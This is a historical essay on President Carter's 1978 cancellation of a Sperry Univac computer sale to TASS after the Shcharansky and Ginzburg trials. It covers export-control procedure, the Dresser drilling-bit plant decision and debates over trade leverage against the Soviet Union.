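# Carter's 1978 block on the sale of a Sperry Univac computer to TASS

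## The computer, the export license and the trials

In July 1978, days after Soviet courts sentenced the dissidents Anatoly Shcharansky and Alexander Ginzburg, President Jimmy Carter canceled the sale of an American computer system to TASS, the Soviet state news agency. Sperry Univac, the computer division of Sperry Rand, was to supply the system, partly to carry press traffic at the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Carter could stop the deal because the system was a controlled product, and the company needed a government export license to ship it to TASS. His administration later reversed the decision, but by late 1979 TASS had signed with a French manufacturer.

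The sale came as trade between the two countries was growing. American exports to the Soviet Union rose from $105.5 million in 1969 to $2.2 billion in 1978, according to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. Computers were among the few American products that Moscow badly wanted and could not easily match. In 1977 Time reported Western estimates that Soviet computing trailed American by three to ten years, depending on the technology. Computers were also awkward to sell because any advanced machine has military uses, whatever the buyer first intends.

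### What TASS ordered

Allen (1978) described the order in *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics*, published in the Minneapolis Star on July 11, about a week before Carter blocked the sale. TASS had reportedly chosen Sperry Univac over IBM and Burroughs to provide a message-switching network, built on Univac 1100 series computers from the company's plant in Roseville, Minnesota. The network would serve TASS and, during the Games, carry foreign news agencies' stories through Moscow. One Sperry Univac official called the deal "a potential order", and a spokesman said it was too sensitive to discuss.

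Message switching moves text among many senders and receivers without wiring each of them to all the others. Every line runs to a central computer, which stores each message in full, reads its address and any mark of urgency, and queues it until the right outgoing line is free. A news agency needs this to get copy from its correspondents to its subscribers.

An army needs a similar system to send orders from headquarters to many units, collect their reports, and put urgent messages first. Directing forces this way is called command and control, and officials at the Defense Department and the CIA worried that the Soviets could use the computer for it. An industry source told Allen that some of these systems "can be modified very easily". American officials had at first told computer firms that Washington would not approve any advanced message-switching network for the Soviets, because they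 assumed that even the experience of running one could help the Soviets improve their military communications.

The Soviets reportedly appealed with two arguments, neither of which answered the military objection. They argued that the United States could not logically demand more freedom for Western reporters in the Soviet Union while denying TASS the chance to modernize its news operation. They also signaled that they would blame the White House for hampering Olympic coverage if the sale fell through.

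The size of the deal is uncertain. Allen put it at about $20 million, while Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* put the canceled sale at $6.8 million. It is unclear why the figures differ.

### How a license application moved through Washington

The Export Administration Act of 1969 was the law in force. It replaced a 1949 statute, and Congress meant it to make policy more favorable to trade. The Act let the government restrict exports to protect national security, further foreign policy, or conserve goods in short supply. About 90 to 95 percent of American exports went out under a general license, which required no application. An advanced computer bound for Moscow needed a validated license, which the seller had to apply for at the Commerce Department's Office of Export Administration.

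The application described the equipment, the price, the buyer and the intended use. According to OTA, Commerce staff then checked the names against a list of known and suspected violators of the export laws and passed the file to a licensing division for computers. Reviewers there asked how sophisticated the machine was, whether it suited the stated purpose, how likely the buyer was to divert it to other work, and whether a foreign supplier could offer something comparable. A policy division then decided which other agencies to consult.

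Several agencies reviewed sales like this one. The Defense Department judged the military risk, the State Department considered the diplomatic issues, and the Energy Department advised on energy and nuclear matters. The CIA supplied intelligence but did not normally make a formal recommendation, according to *Export Controls* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Difficult cases went to an Operating Committee of senior staff, which met weekly and could decide only by unanimous vote.

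One department's objection could therefore delay a sale but not block it. A disputed case could go up through higher-ranking committees to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. Few got that far. The cabinet board took up four disputed cases in 1975 and three in 1976, then stopped meeting and handled occasional matters by memorandum. OTA lists the TASS computer as one of the rare cases the president decided himself, and his advisers disagreed about it.

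Even if Washington had approved the sale, it would still have needed clearance from CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and 14 allies used this Paris-based body to restrict strategic exports to communist states. CoCom had no treaty basis and no enforcement powers. Its members kept common lists of embargoed goods, and a government that wanted to let one of its firms sell a listed item needed the other members to agree unanimously to an exception.

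The United States had the strictest export rules of any CoCom member, yet it filed about half of all requests for exceptions, probably because American firms led the world in computers. In 1977 the members turned down only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. Allen therefore described CoCom's consent as routine once the United States had approved a sale. The main hurdle for a firm like Sperry Univac was getting that approval from its own government.

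### Two grounds for saying no

A national security control restricts exports to keep a product or technology from adding to an adversary's military strength. A foreign policy control restricts them to punish, influence or signal disapproval of another government's conduct. Until 1977 Commerce sometimes left unclear which kind it was applying by refusing licenses in the "national interest", a ground not found in the Act. Congress then amended the Act to require the government to tell rejected applicants which legal basis it was using.

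To refuse a computer on security grounds, officials have to argue from what it can do, who will run it, and what the buyer's armed forces would gain. The 1977 amendments made such refusals harder by requiring the Defense Department, before it recommended against a sale, to find that the export would contribute significantly to the other country's military potential, to the detriment of American security. A refusal on foreign policy grounds needs no such finding, because the objection is to the buyer's government. GAO gives the example of leg irons and shackles, which the United States restricted on its own in support of its human rights policy.

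The allies shared most of the security controls through CoCom, whereas the United States generally applied its foreign policy controls alone. Under the Act, officials had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get a comparable product from another country, before refusing a license for security reasons, but the Act had no such requirement for foreign policy refusals. GAO also complained that the government's regular reports to Congress did not explain what the foreign policy controls were meant to achieve or whether they were achieving it.

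A refusal the year before the TASS affair, by contrast, rested on security grounds. Control Data, also a Minnesota company, had tried for three years to sell Moscow a large computer called the Cyber 76 for $13 million. The computer was said to be for weather forecasting, as part of a worldwide system sponsored by the United Nations. Control Data promised that its own technicians would tend the machine and that its programming would raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task. Defense Department scientists were not reassured. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency already used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data, decipher intercepted codes and analyze the tracking of Soviet submarines. Carter at first favored the sale but changed his mind, and the Commerce Department refused the license.

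Time called this a sound decision. If the Pentagon used such machines for intelligence work, the Soviet military could too. It is less clear how much the Soviets would have gained. GAO quotes a 1976 report written for the Murphy Commission, a federal inquiry into how the government conducted foreign policy. The report found that the Soviet military seemed able to make up for its lack of large computers with time, labor and different doctrine, and that importing them would apparently not have made it more capable. The report did predict real military gains from small, special-purpose machines and purpose-built software.

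### The altered machine

OTA's study attributes the cancellation of the Univac sale to displeasure at the treatment of Soviet dissidents, and a later chapter says that the government stopped the sale "for foreign policy reasons". The order resembled the Cyber 76 case in that it involved a Minnesota computer, a civilian purpose and a nervous Pentagon. One difference counts against treating it as a repeat: the TASS machine had already been modified to reduce its capabilities before the cancellation, which OTA reports as an irony. Manufacturers could make such modifications before export, which people in the trade called lobotomizing, but the process was expensive and made the computer less attractive to the buyer.

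The timing also suggests that the security objection was on its way to being settled, and that Carter refused the machine because of what the Soviet government had done to its critics. On July 11 Allen reported that the application was still pending at Commerce and that the trade weekly Electronic News expected a favorable ruling, provided the system had proper safeguards. Carter canceled the sale about a week later. In the meantime the courts had passed sentence, and no known discovery about the computer explains the change.

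That is still an inference. OTA does not specify what the modification removed, or whether it satisfied the Defense Department and the CIA. Soviet operators would still have learned how to run a message switch from a weaker one, which had been part of the original worry. Elsewhere in the study, OTA uses a large computer sold to "TASS or Aeroflot" as its example of a civilian machine that the buyer might reprogram for military work or move to another site. It adds that monitoring was not foolproof and that a threat to take the equipment back would have had almost no credibility. Nearly 2,000 license applications overran the legal limit of 90 days in 1978, so although approval was expected, the TASS order might have stalled among the agencies even without the trials. The trials probably kept TASS from getting its Univac, but nobody can be sure the license would otherwise have gone through.

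### The trials

Shcharansky was 30, Jewish, and an unemployed computer programmer. He was active among the refuseniks, Soviet citizens who had been refused permission to emigrate, and often interpreted for them when they met foreign reporters. He also belonged to the Moscow Helsinki Group, which documented Soviet violations of the human rights promises in the 1975 Helsinki accords. The charges appear in *Shcharansky. Indictment, July 1978* (1978), part of the Chronicle of Current Events, an underground bulletin in which Soviet rights activists recorded arrests and trials. Prosecutors accused him of committing treason by spying and by helping a foreign government act against the Soviet Union, and of sending abroad material that defamed the Soviet system.

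The espionage charge rested on lists of refuseniks. According to the indictment, Shcharansky had sent the West information about 1,300 people who held state secrets and about 200 enterprises. It also said he had given lists to Robert Toth, the Moscow correspondent of the Los Angeles Times, whom the prosecutors called an agent of American military intelligence. Toth denied being a spy. The Chronicle replied that activists had kept such lists openly for years and often read them over the telephone to supporters abroad.

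One of the lists concerned the sale of Western technology. Activists began it in February 1977 to record about 70 people whom the state would not let leave because of supposedly secret work, and where they had worked. The compilers reasoned that if an officially open institute really did secret work, foreign firms should not sell it complex equipment, and if it did not, the state had no ground for refusing the visas. The Chronicle maintains that Shcharansky did not help prepare this list.

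Prosecutors also accused Shcharansky of helping to bring about the Jackson-Vanik amendment, a 1974 American law that tied normal tariffs and export credits for communist countries to freedom of emigration. Shcharansky answered that the amendment dated from 1972, before he had applied to leave. Carter responded to the verdict by blocking the computer sale, which was the kind of pressure that prosecutors had accused Shcharansky of inviting.

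The Chronicle of Current Events' *Shcharansky Trial, Jul ’78* (1978) records that Shcharansky pleaded not guilty and called the charge absurd. The court heard the espionage evidence behind closed doors on July 11 and the first half of July 12. No documents in the case bore a "secret" stamp, and nobody read out any of the lists, although a specialist's report held that the facts in them, taken together, amounted to a state secret. The judge disallowed many of Shcharansky's questions to witnesses. Carter had categorically denied that Shcharansky spied for the United States. On July 14 the court sentenced Shcharansky to 13 years in prison and a hard-labor camp.

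Ginzburg, a veteran dissident, belonged to the same Helsinki group and ran a fund that the exiled novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn had set up for the families of political prisoners. A court in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow, tried him that week for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda and on July 13 sentenced him to eight years. A third activist, the Lithuanian Viktoras Petkus, received ten years. Time's *The Shcharansky Trial* described a storm of protest throughout the Western world that even the leader of the Italian Communist Party joined.

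Two American reporters in Moscow, Craig Whitney of the New York Times and Harold Piper of the Baltimore Sun, were also in court that month, in a civil libel suit brought by Soviet state television. Both had reported that people close to the Georgian dissident Zviad Gamsakhurdia doubted that his televised confession was genuine. The court ruled against the reporters and ordered them to publish retractions.

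## How the White House made and announced the decision

Carter ordered the sale blocked on Tuesday, July 18, 1978, four days after the court sentenced Shcharansky. The White House had been studying the sale since before the verdicts, and while Carter was still abroad, a Washington newspaper had reported that it was off.

### From the trials to the order

On July 8, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance condemned the coming trials, warning in *Statement by Secretary of State Vance* (1978) that they "inevitably affect the climate of our relations". By July 12 the White House was considering whether to stop the sales of the TASS computer and a $144 million plant for making oil-drilling bits, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S., European Allies Urged to Protest Against the Soviet Trials* (1978). Dresser Industries of Dallas had contracted to sell the plant to the Soviets. Zbigniew Brzezinski,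 Carter's national security adviser, reportedly favored a ban, and the State and Commerce Departments opposed it.

Carter was also under pressure from Congress. Both houses passed a resolution expressing dismay at the trials, and a group of House members wanted him to go further and tell Moscow that the trials would affect future agreements on "strategic and economic issues".

The sentences came on July 13 and 14, as the leaders of the main industrial democracies gathered in Bonn for an economic summit. Carter was still there on July 16, when the Associated Press picked up a story from the Washington Star. The AP's report, printed in the University Daily Kansan (1978) on July 17, cited Senate sources who said the administration had decided to postpone the computer sale indefinitely. The Star also quoted Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, as saying the sale had been blocked, and reported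 that Carter was ready to hold up Dresser's license.

Carter flew home on July 17. Less than 24 hours later he told Commerce Secretary Juanita Kreps to reject the application, according to another AP story, The Michigan Daily's *Carter rebuffs Soviets; cancels computer deal* (1978). The paper is dated Wednesday, July 19, and the story places the order "yesterday", so Carter gave it on July 18. The Detroit Jewish News (1978) put Carter's action on the Wednesday, probably because his press secretary, Jody Powell, confirmed it publicly that day.

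That same Tuesday, the Moscow court ruled against the two American reporters in the libel suit. A CBS news report preserved by Past Daily, an archive of old broadcasts, gives the order of events in Washington. The State Department first said it would move slowly on any retaliation. Hours later, news came that the White House would summon Soviet officials to review the status of TASS's San Francisco bureau, and the computer announcement followed in the late afternoon. The libel ruling may have hurried the announcement, but it cannot have prompted the refusal, which had leaked two days earlier.

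Reports differ on whether Carter rejected an application or revoked a license. Powell confirmed that Carter had "revoked a license", according to the AP story in the University Daily Kansan of July 20. A rejection is more likely, because Allen had found the application still pending on July 11 and the Commerce Department official who confirmed the decision described it as a rejection.

### What else Carter could have done

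The bureau review concerned Soviet reporters in the United States, so it would have answered the treatment of American reporters in kind. Official exchanges were another possible target. The two governments had 11 agreements to cooperate in fields such as housing, space, health and the environment. On July 12, William Korey of the Jewish organization B'nai B'rith had urged Washington to reexamine them.

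The administration cut back on these exchanges but did not end any agreement. On July 25 the State Department announced that it was deferring senior officials' visits to the Soviet Union on a case-by-case basis, The Michigan Daily's *Officials' Soviet trips curtailed* (1978) reported. An assistant housing secretary had just called off a trip to Moscow, the third high-level mission canceled that month. Lower-level planning continued, and the department's spokesman, Hodding Carter, said exchanges could pick up again once the atmosphere improved.

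Arms control missions were exempt. Hodding Carter said that arms talks were too important to be linked to human rights. The House members' resolution had proposed such a link, which would have made the talks depend on Soviet conduct on human rights.

Carter refused the sale of the computer, which was intended partly for the 1980 Moscow Olympics, but he still supported the Games. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, a Democrat and a leading critic of Soviet policy, wanted the United States to lead an effort to move them out of Moscow, charging that the Russians were "trying to clear out the dissidents before the games". Carter did not take this up. At a news conference on July 20, he said that the decision on a boycott belonged to the United States Olympic Committee and that he hoped American athletes would go.

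Grain was a much larger export, but Time pointed out that a ban would have hurt American farmers and caused a political backlash at home. Good Soviet harvests that year would also have weakened the threat.

### Brzezinski against Kreps

Brzezinski and his allies in Congress argued that Carter had to answer the trials with more than words. They also thought trade could give Washington leverage, because the Soviet Union faced an energy shortage and depended increasingly on American technology. They reasoned that if Washington banned certain exports, Moscow might make political concessions to get them back.

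Jackson wanted an embargo on both the computer and the Dresser plant. An embargo on both fitted the argument better than stopping the computer alone, because only the plant would have helped with the energy shortage.

Kreps led the other side, with support from the State and Treasury Departments. They expected a trade cutoff to cost American companies business without softening Moscow's treatment of dissidents. The United States supplied only a small share of Soviet imports, and other countries were eager to sell. One senior official asked Time whether the Russians would really "free dissidents over a computer that they could buy from the French". Kreps thought trade pressure could work in some cases, but that these were "very few and far between".

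Brzezinski's and Kreps's camps disagreed mainly about how badly the Soviets needed American goods. Brzezinski's case was strongest for oil equipment, on which Powell said the United States had a virtual monopoly. Carter refused the computer sale, although Kreps had her best case there because the Soviets could hope to find a replacement.

In its report on the announcement, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency described Carter as caught between foreign policy advisers who favored "quiet diplomacy" and anger in the Commerce Department and the country. That is hard to reconcile with Time's account or with the agency's own earlier story, in which Commerce opposed a ban. A Commerce spokesman also told reporters that Kreps did not think Carter's decision was the right way to handle the situation, but added, "But he's made a decision and she's got to comply with it."

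### A leak, a confirmation and a briefing

Carter did not announce the decision himself. Some reporters learned of it through a leak, and Stanley Marcuss, a senior Commerce official under Kreps, confirmed it. The White House and the State Department at first declined to comment. Marcuss indicated that Carter was responding to the trials of Shcharansky and Ginzburg. When Powell confirmed the decision the next day, he refused to say whether it was a reprisal.

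Carter also explained his decision to about 20 members of Congress at the White House. Most of those who spoke to reporters approved, though for different reasons and with different reservations:

- Byrd called the decision "an appropriate step" that backed up American criticism with concrete action.
- Representative Barber Conable, a New York Republican, called it "a half measure", but also appropriate.
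- Jackson applauded it, but he still wanted the Dresser sale blocked and worried that the government had already approved it.
- Senator Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, said that everyone at the meeting understood and approved, but he doubted that the refusal would work.

Church did not think one could "prick the paw of the Russian bear and convert it to a lamb". He argued that Russia had been a police state for centuries, both before and under Soviet rule, and that direct reprisals had not worked. He had more faith in the open indignation of free peoples. He said the group did not discuss withdrawing from the Olympics or moving them.

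### Carter's account and Moscow's reply

The first question at the July 20 news conference was how far Carter meant to go with reprisals and what he hoped to accomplish. Carter (1978), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that the Soviet government had signed the Helsinki accords voluntarily and was now punishing people for monitoring whether it kept them. He said the United States had expressed its displeasure "in a very moderate way" and denied pursuing a "vendetta". He accepted that the United States could not interfere in Soviet internal affairs and said he would like more trade with the Soviet Union.

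Carter's answer came close to admitting the connection that Powell had refused to make, because he was asked about reprisals and replied by talking about the trials. But he did not mention the computer or oil equipment, or say what he hoped to accomplish. Later in the news conference he said he would like to see the prisoners released but would not discuss negotiations. He set no condition for letting the computer sale go ahead. His public explanation therefore fits a protest better than a bargaining move, although he may have made demands in private.

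Moscow had begun to respond before Carter gave the order. On July 16 Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, wrote that Americans who wanted to break off trade and scientific ties were losing "all sense of reality". It argued that the United States needed détente and business cooperation as much as the Soviet Union did, and blamed the "military-industrial complex" for the hostility. After the announcement Pravda called trade sanctions "an old, rusty instrument of pressure and blackmail". Izvestia, the government newspaper, warned of "a road of confrontation".

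### The oil license rule and the Dresser plant

Carter paired the refusal with a new rule that, from August 1, required companies to get a license to sell any oil production equipment to the Soviet Union. They had previously been free to ship some of this equipment, such as submersible pumps. The rule let the government block individual sales but did not ban any equipment outright.

Officials gave two different reasons for the rule. Marcuss said the equipment was technically going onto a list of goods that "raise national security concern". Powell said the listing gave the president more "flexibility in the conduct of American foreign policy". Powell's explanation fits the circumstances better, because Carter imposed the rule on the day he blocked the computer sale and neither man cited a new military use for the equipment.

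The new rule had little immediate effect on the Dresser plant, which was so sophisticated that it already needed a license. Commerce had approved the technology for the plant, and Marcuss said the government would not revoke that approval. But an electron-beam welder, which joins metal parts with a focused stream of electrons, was still under review, and Carter could have disrupted the project by refusing this key piece of equipment. Time said he might ban the sale within weeks, while the Jewish Telegraphic Agency understood that he would allow it.

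The strongest objections came from the Pentagon. A task force under J. Fred Bucy, president of the electronics company Texas Instruments, advised against the sale. In *Technology Transfers to Russia*, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, who strongly opposed the sale, wrote that the task force believed the plant would help the Soviets develop their oil without further Western support and compete with American drillers abroad. According to her column, Carter approved the sale on September 6 against the advice of the Defense and Energy Departments and Brzezinski. Supporters of such sales argued that more Soviet oil would ease the world shortage.

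Brzezinski had also written to Carter about the case in a secret memorandum, published as document 141 in *July–December 1978*, a chapter of the State Department's record of Carter's Soviet policy. The volume's index links the memorandum to Dresser and Bucy. Carter initialed it and wrote, "Jody [Powell] is preparing statement." Its file covers August to December, so it probably relates to the final Dresser decision rather than the July debate. No comparable memorandum on the TASS computer is known, and the account of how Carter reached that decision rests mostly on press reports.

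The approval angered some members of Congress. Late in the 1978 session, 67 House members from both parties asked Carter to freeze all technology transfers to communist countries until Congress could review the export law in 1979.

The Dresser sale was still controversial four years later. Bailey (1982), a member of President Reagan's National Security Council staff, complained in the memorandum *Strategic Technology Transfer* that the Carter administration had granted the license "despite the objections of the security community". Citing a CIA report on Soviet tungsten imports, Bailey wrote that the Soviets still could not make a decent drill bit but were using the technology in armor-piercing ammunition. If he was right, the sale did military harm that Bucy did not raise in his reported objections, which were about oil. But Bailey was arguing for caution about such exports, and a short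 memorandum is weak evidence of what Soviet factories were doing.

The licensing rule also had critics inside the Reagan administration. An undated paper at the Reagan Library noted that the United States still required licenses for all oil and gas exploration and production equipment, whether or not CoCom controlled it, and concluded that the only concrete effect of American policy had been to shift business to European suppliers. By then Reagan had extended the controls to pipeline and refinery equipment, so the paper's conclusion applies to more than Carter's 1978 rule.

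### Why the smaller sale was the one to go

The Dresser deal was worth about 21 times as much as the computer by Time's figures, and about seven times as much at Allen's higher price for the computer. Time expected American non-farm exports to the Soviet Union to total about $400 million in 1978. By Time's figures, the Dresser contract equaled more than a third of that sum and the computer less than 2 percent.

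Carter refused the weakened computer but approved a plant that the Defense Department opposed, so military risk does not explain the choice well. The choice also did not follow either camp's advice on trade pressure, since Brzezinski's argument supported stopping the plant and Kreps's supported allowing both sales.

The refusal makes more sense as a protest that Carter wanted to keep limited. It gave Congress something concrete, cost American business little and left the larger Dresser contract alone. Blocking the computer was also easier because the TASS application was apparently still pending. Commerce had already approved part of the Dresser deal, so stopping that would have meant reversing a government decision.

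Carter may also have hoped that threatening to block oil equipment sales would be more effective than banning them immediately. The new rule let him block sales later, and Powell's remark about flexibility suggests this was part of the plan. But he approved the Dresser plant seven weeks later, while Shcharansky and Ginzburg were still in prison. That gave Moscow reason to doubt that he would block a large sale over their treatment.

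## Whether withholding a computer could change Soviet conduct

Blocking the sale could change how Moscow treated dissidents only if Soviet leaders wanted the computer enough to make a political concession for it. They probably did not. TASS could look for another supplier, Carter had not publicly said what the Soviets would have to do to get the license, and controlling dissent mattered far more to Soviet leaders than a news agency's equipment.

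### One sale for one set of trials

Linkage means making cooperation on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. In tactical linkage, a government ties a specific concession or sanction to a specific act on an unrelated issue, as Carter did when he refused the sale of a message switch in response to Shcharansky's trial. In diffuse linkage, officials warn more generally that bad conduct in one area will harm the whole relationship, as Vance did before the trials.

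In the RAND paper *Executive and Congressional Use of Security Linkage During the Late 1970s*, Skinner (1994) found that members of Congress tended to make tight, tactical links, while executive officials usually made diffuse ones. She traced the difference partly to domestic politics. She also argued that American officials' use of linkage had as much to do with the politics of defense at home as with changing Soviet behavior abroad, which was commonly seen as its main purpose.

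In blocking one sale over one set of trials, Carter acted more like a member of Congress than a typical executive official in Skinner's account. But he did not attach the kind of condition Congress would normally have written into a law, which was closer to the executive pattern. Skinner was also studying linkage in security policy, and Carter's officials had refused to tie arms talks to human rights, so the case is a partial exception to her pattern and weak evidence against it.

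### What the computer was worth to Moscow

Leverage depends on how much worse off the buyer would be with the next-best supplier. Suppose the Univac was worth *V* to the Soviets and the best alternative was worth *A*, both net of price and delay. A refusal would then leave them worse off by *V − A*. If they would lose *C* by making the concession Washington wanted, conceding makes sense only if *V − A* is greater than *C*.

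Doubt about Washington's intentions makes it harder to change Soviet conduct by withholding a computer. Let *p* be the chance that Washington refuses the license if Moscow defies it, and *q* the chance that it refuses even if Moscow concedes. Moscow's expected gain from conceding is (*p − q*)(*V − A*). If the chance of refusal is 90 percent after defiance and 40 percent after a concession, that gain is half what it would be if Washington were certain to refuse after defiance and certain to grant the license after a concession.

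There are no known figures for *V* or *A*, but the price gives some idea of the scale. At $6.8 million, the computer equaled about 1.7 percent of the non-farm American exports to the Soviet Union that *Time* expected for 1978, and about 0.3 percent of all American exports there that year, including grain. Allen's price of $20 million would raise these shares to 5 percent and 0.9 percent.

Even the smaller shares overstate the loss, because TASS kept the money it would have spent on the Univac. If the Univac had been worth $13.6 million to TASS, twice its price, and a French system at the same price had been worth three quarters as much, the refusal would have cost the Soviets $3.4 million.

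The real loss could have been larger. OTA found that the United States had very few effective monopolies in the technology Moscow wanted, but it listed computers and some advanced oil and gas drilling equipment as the main plausible exceptions. The two competitors Allen named were also American, which suggests that TASS preferred American machines. A system that arrived after the summer of 1980 would also have been too late for the Olympics.

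The Univac on offer had reduced capabilities, which made it easier for a foreign machine to match. France was also a likely seller. According to OTA, France and Japan had largely separated their trade with communist countries from the rest of their foreign policy and judged each deal on its economic merits. A comparable French system would probably have needed CoCom's consent, which gave Washington a chance to object, but CoCom membership did not oblige France to help punish the Soviet Union for a trial.

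Even if every foreign supplier had refused, the Soviets might have built a system themselves. OTA thought they could probably produce any technology they wanted badly enough, although doing so would take resources from other parts of the economy.

What the Soviet leadership stood to lose by conceding is much harder to quantify, but it far exceeded any plausible value for the TASS computer. OTA thought that tolerating dissent would put at risk "the basic authoritarian structure and ideological identity of the political system". It described such a change as, in a real sense, a political revolution. To bring it about, trade pressure would almost certainly need support from other pressures and inducements, coordinated with the allies.

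According to OTA, the Soviet government regarded suppressing dissent as a vital interest but had shown some flexibility in how it handled individuals. It had let several of the best-known dissidents emigrate, or forced them to. A private request to let Shcharansky leave would therefore have had a better chance than a demand that Moscow stop trying people like him. A public demand for his release would have been harder to accept because it would have made national pride the issue. One American official made this point to Time in July 1978: "We are challenging the Russian manhood."

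### A threat, a penalty and a signal

A threat can work only if the other side learns of it before acting and knows what would avert the penalty. By July 12 the press had reported that the White House was considering stopping the sale, so Soviet leaders may have guessed that they would lose the computer if the sentences were harsh. But Carter had not publicly told them so, and no one had publicly assured them that lighter sentences would save the sale.

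Carter gave the order after the sentences, which made it a penalty. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* called it retaliation, a description Carter's press secretary would not confirm. A penalty comes too late to prevent the act it punishes, but it can discourage similar acts if the other side expects the same treatment again, or win a prisoner's early release if the punishing government explains what would end the penalty.

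The administration soon gave Moscow reason to expect milder treatment. That fall, after Carter approved the Dresser plant, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries approved 22 licenses for energy projects, according to *The United States Trade Imbalance* (1979), a Heritage Foundation paper on American exports. Appleton's law journal comment *Dresser Industries* (1984) notes that officials examined oil and gas technology more closely under Carter's 1978 controls but eventually granted the licenses.

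A signal to audiences at home can work without any concession from Moscow, as long as members of Congress and voters conclude that the president has responded. The Heritage paper described the oil controls in similar terms, as an attempt "to relay American discontent". By this standard the computer decision did fairly well, since most of the lawmakers who spoke after Carter's briefing approved of it. Jackson wanted more because the decision required little sacrifice from the United States.

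The West could also protest without restricting trade. That same week, more than 400 scientists signed a personal "statement of conscience" to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in support of Shcharansky. Scientists who had taken part in exchange programs also told OTA's researchers, or argued in the debate OTA surveyed, that contact with the West made it harder for the Soviet government to repress their colleagues unnoticed. If they were right, cutting contacts in protest could reduce the West's influence over the cases that prompted the protest.

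### The case for pressure and the reply

The journal Foreign Policy carried the wider argument over trade pressure that fall. In *Trade, Technology and Leverage*, Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist who had recently served on Brzezinski's staff, argued that Washington should loosen or tighten trade as Soviet conduct changed. The economists Franklyn Holzman and Richard Portes replied in *The Limits of Pressure* that the United States had much less leverage than Huntington supposed, because the Soviets could turn to other suppliers or manage without.

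According to OTA's study, supporters of pressure thought the Soviet Union imported Western technology to make up for an inflexible, unproductive economy. In their view, selling it that technology strengthened an adversary, and doing so on cheap credit amounted to foreign aid. They therefore wanted something in return, and they believed Soviet leaders would make basic changes only under outside pressure.

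Supporters of détente also thought trade could influence Moscow, but gradually, as growing contacts gave Soviet leaders more to lose. They feared that open pressure would strengthen Soviet hardliners. Their opponents replied that hardliners gained whenever the United States failed to defend its interests.

OTA pointed out a difficulty with combining the two approaches. A government has little to threaten until trade has grown, and by then the pressure may no longer be necessary. American trade with the Soviets gave Washington little leverage in 1978. Time put non-farm exports at $819 million in 1976 and expected about half that in 1978.

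OTA agreed with the supporters of pressure that the Soviet Union needed some imported technology and would probably need more. But it saw little sign that Soviet leaders feared unrest if the civilian economy suffered, and it thought they were unlikely to change a basic policy for any single import. Attempts at leverage could also do lasting damage to American exporters' reputation as reliable suppliers, and even a successful attempt might lead Moscow to make sure it never again needed Western technology so badly.

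Becker's 1984 RAND study for the Defense Department, *Economic Leverage on the Soviet Union in the 1980s*, distinguished dependence from vulnerability. A country depends on trade if giving it up would be costly. Its vulnerability also depends on the other suppliers in the market and its willingness to bear the cost. Becker thought the West's best chance was to attach large economic benefits or penalties to fairly minor political goals. Most past attempts had attached small ones to major goals, and he doubted that a democracy could keep up a trade fight for anything less than a major goal.

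His main example was the grain embargo that Carter imposed in 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Grain was a far larger export than one computer, yet the Soviets replaced most of the embargoed grain with supplies from Argentina, Australia, Canada and the European Community.

Blocking the TASS sale was a small penalty with an unstated goal, so it is a poor test of Huntington's argument about trade policy as a whole. Holzman and Portes's objection applies more directly, because the Soviet Union could easily replace a single purchase.

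### Jackson-Vanik and the emigration figures

The Jackson-Vanik amendment was a much stronger attempt at leverage, because it affected the whole trading relationship and stated its condition, free emigration, in law. Emigration was also a more promising target than dissent, because in OTA's view Soviet leaders cared less about it, and because outsiders could count the people who left.

OTA gives 1965 as the first year of significant Jewish emigration, with 1,500 exit permits. The numbers for the 1970s were much larger:

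| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| 1971 | more than 14,000 |
| 1972 | 31,500 |
| 1973 | almost 35,000 |
| 1974 | 20,700 |
| 1975 | 13,300 |
| 1976 | 14,300 |
| 1977 | 16,700 |
| 1978 | nearly 30,000 |
| 1979 | perhaps 50,000 (projected) |

Congress passed the amendment in December 1974. About two thirds of the fall in Jewish emigration between 1973 and 1975 came in 1974, before the amendment became law. Critics could still cite the low numbers from 1975 to 1977 as proof that it had backfired. Time took this view in 1978, reporting that exit visas had slowed immediately and that even some American Jewish organizations were coming to accept that trade threats could not help.

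Some people who thought Moscow controlled how many Jews emigrated suggested that it might have let more leave in the early 1970s to head off the amendment, cut the number in defiance once Congress was set on passing it, and raised it again in 1978 to win Senate support for an arms treaty. If so, the threat of the law worked better than the law itself. Others thought the law had forced Moscow to allow more emigration than it otherwise would have, but only after a delay.

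Igor Birman, an economist on OTA's advisory panel, linked the changes in emigration after 1971 to how many Jews wanted to leave. The 1973 Middle East war had made Israel look dangerous, and its economy had trouble absorbing professionals. Emigration to the United States rose throughout the years when emigration to Israel fell. Limited and unconfirmed surveys of Soviet Jews suggested that the authorities consistently refused only a small share of applications, probably under 5 percent. If Birman was right, the amendment neither raised nor lowered emigration significantly.

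The number of applications to leave could have helped settle the dispute, because a drop in departures could result from fewer applications or more refusals. The Soviet government kept that number secret, and OTA reached no definite conclusion.

Romania and Hungary offer better evidence that stating a condition can work. Both assured Washington that their citizens could emigrate, and received annual waivers that gave them normal tariffs and access to credits. But they were smaller countries seeking a broad trade benefit, and the Office of Technology Assessment called any lesson for the Soviet Union speculative.

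In 1978, the year Carter blocked the TASS sale, Soviet authorities let nearly twice as many Jews leave as in 1977 while sending Shcharansky and Ginzburg to prison. This fits OTA's view that Moscow had more room to bargain over emigration than over dissent.

### What became of the order and the prisoners

The official who had told Time that the Russians could buy such a computer from the French was right. By late 1979, TASS had signed a contract with a French manufacturer. The replacement may have been worse or more expensive, and TASS lost time with the Olympics approaching. But it did find another supplier, and Sperry Univac lost the order.

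When Washington later reversed its refusal, Shcharansky was still in prison, so the reversal cannot have been a reward for freeing him. The Soviets released Ginzburg sooner, in April 1979, when they sent him and four other prisoners to New York in exchange for two Soviet employees of the United Nations whom an American court had convicted of spying.

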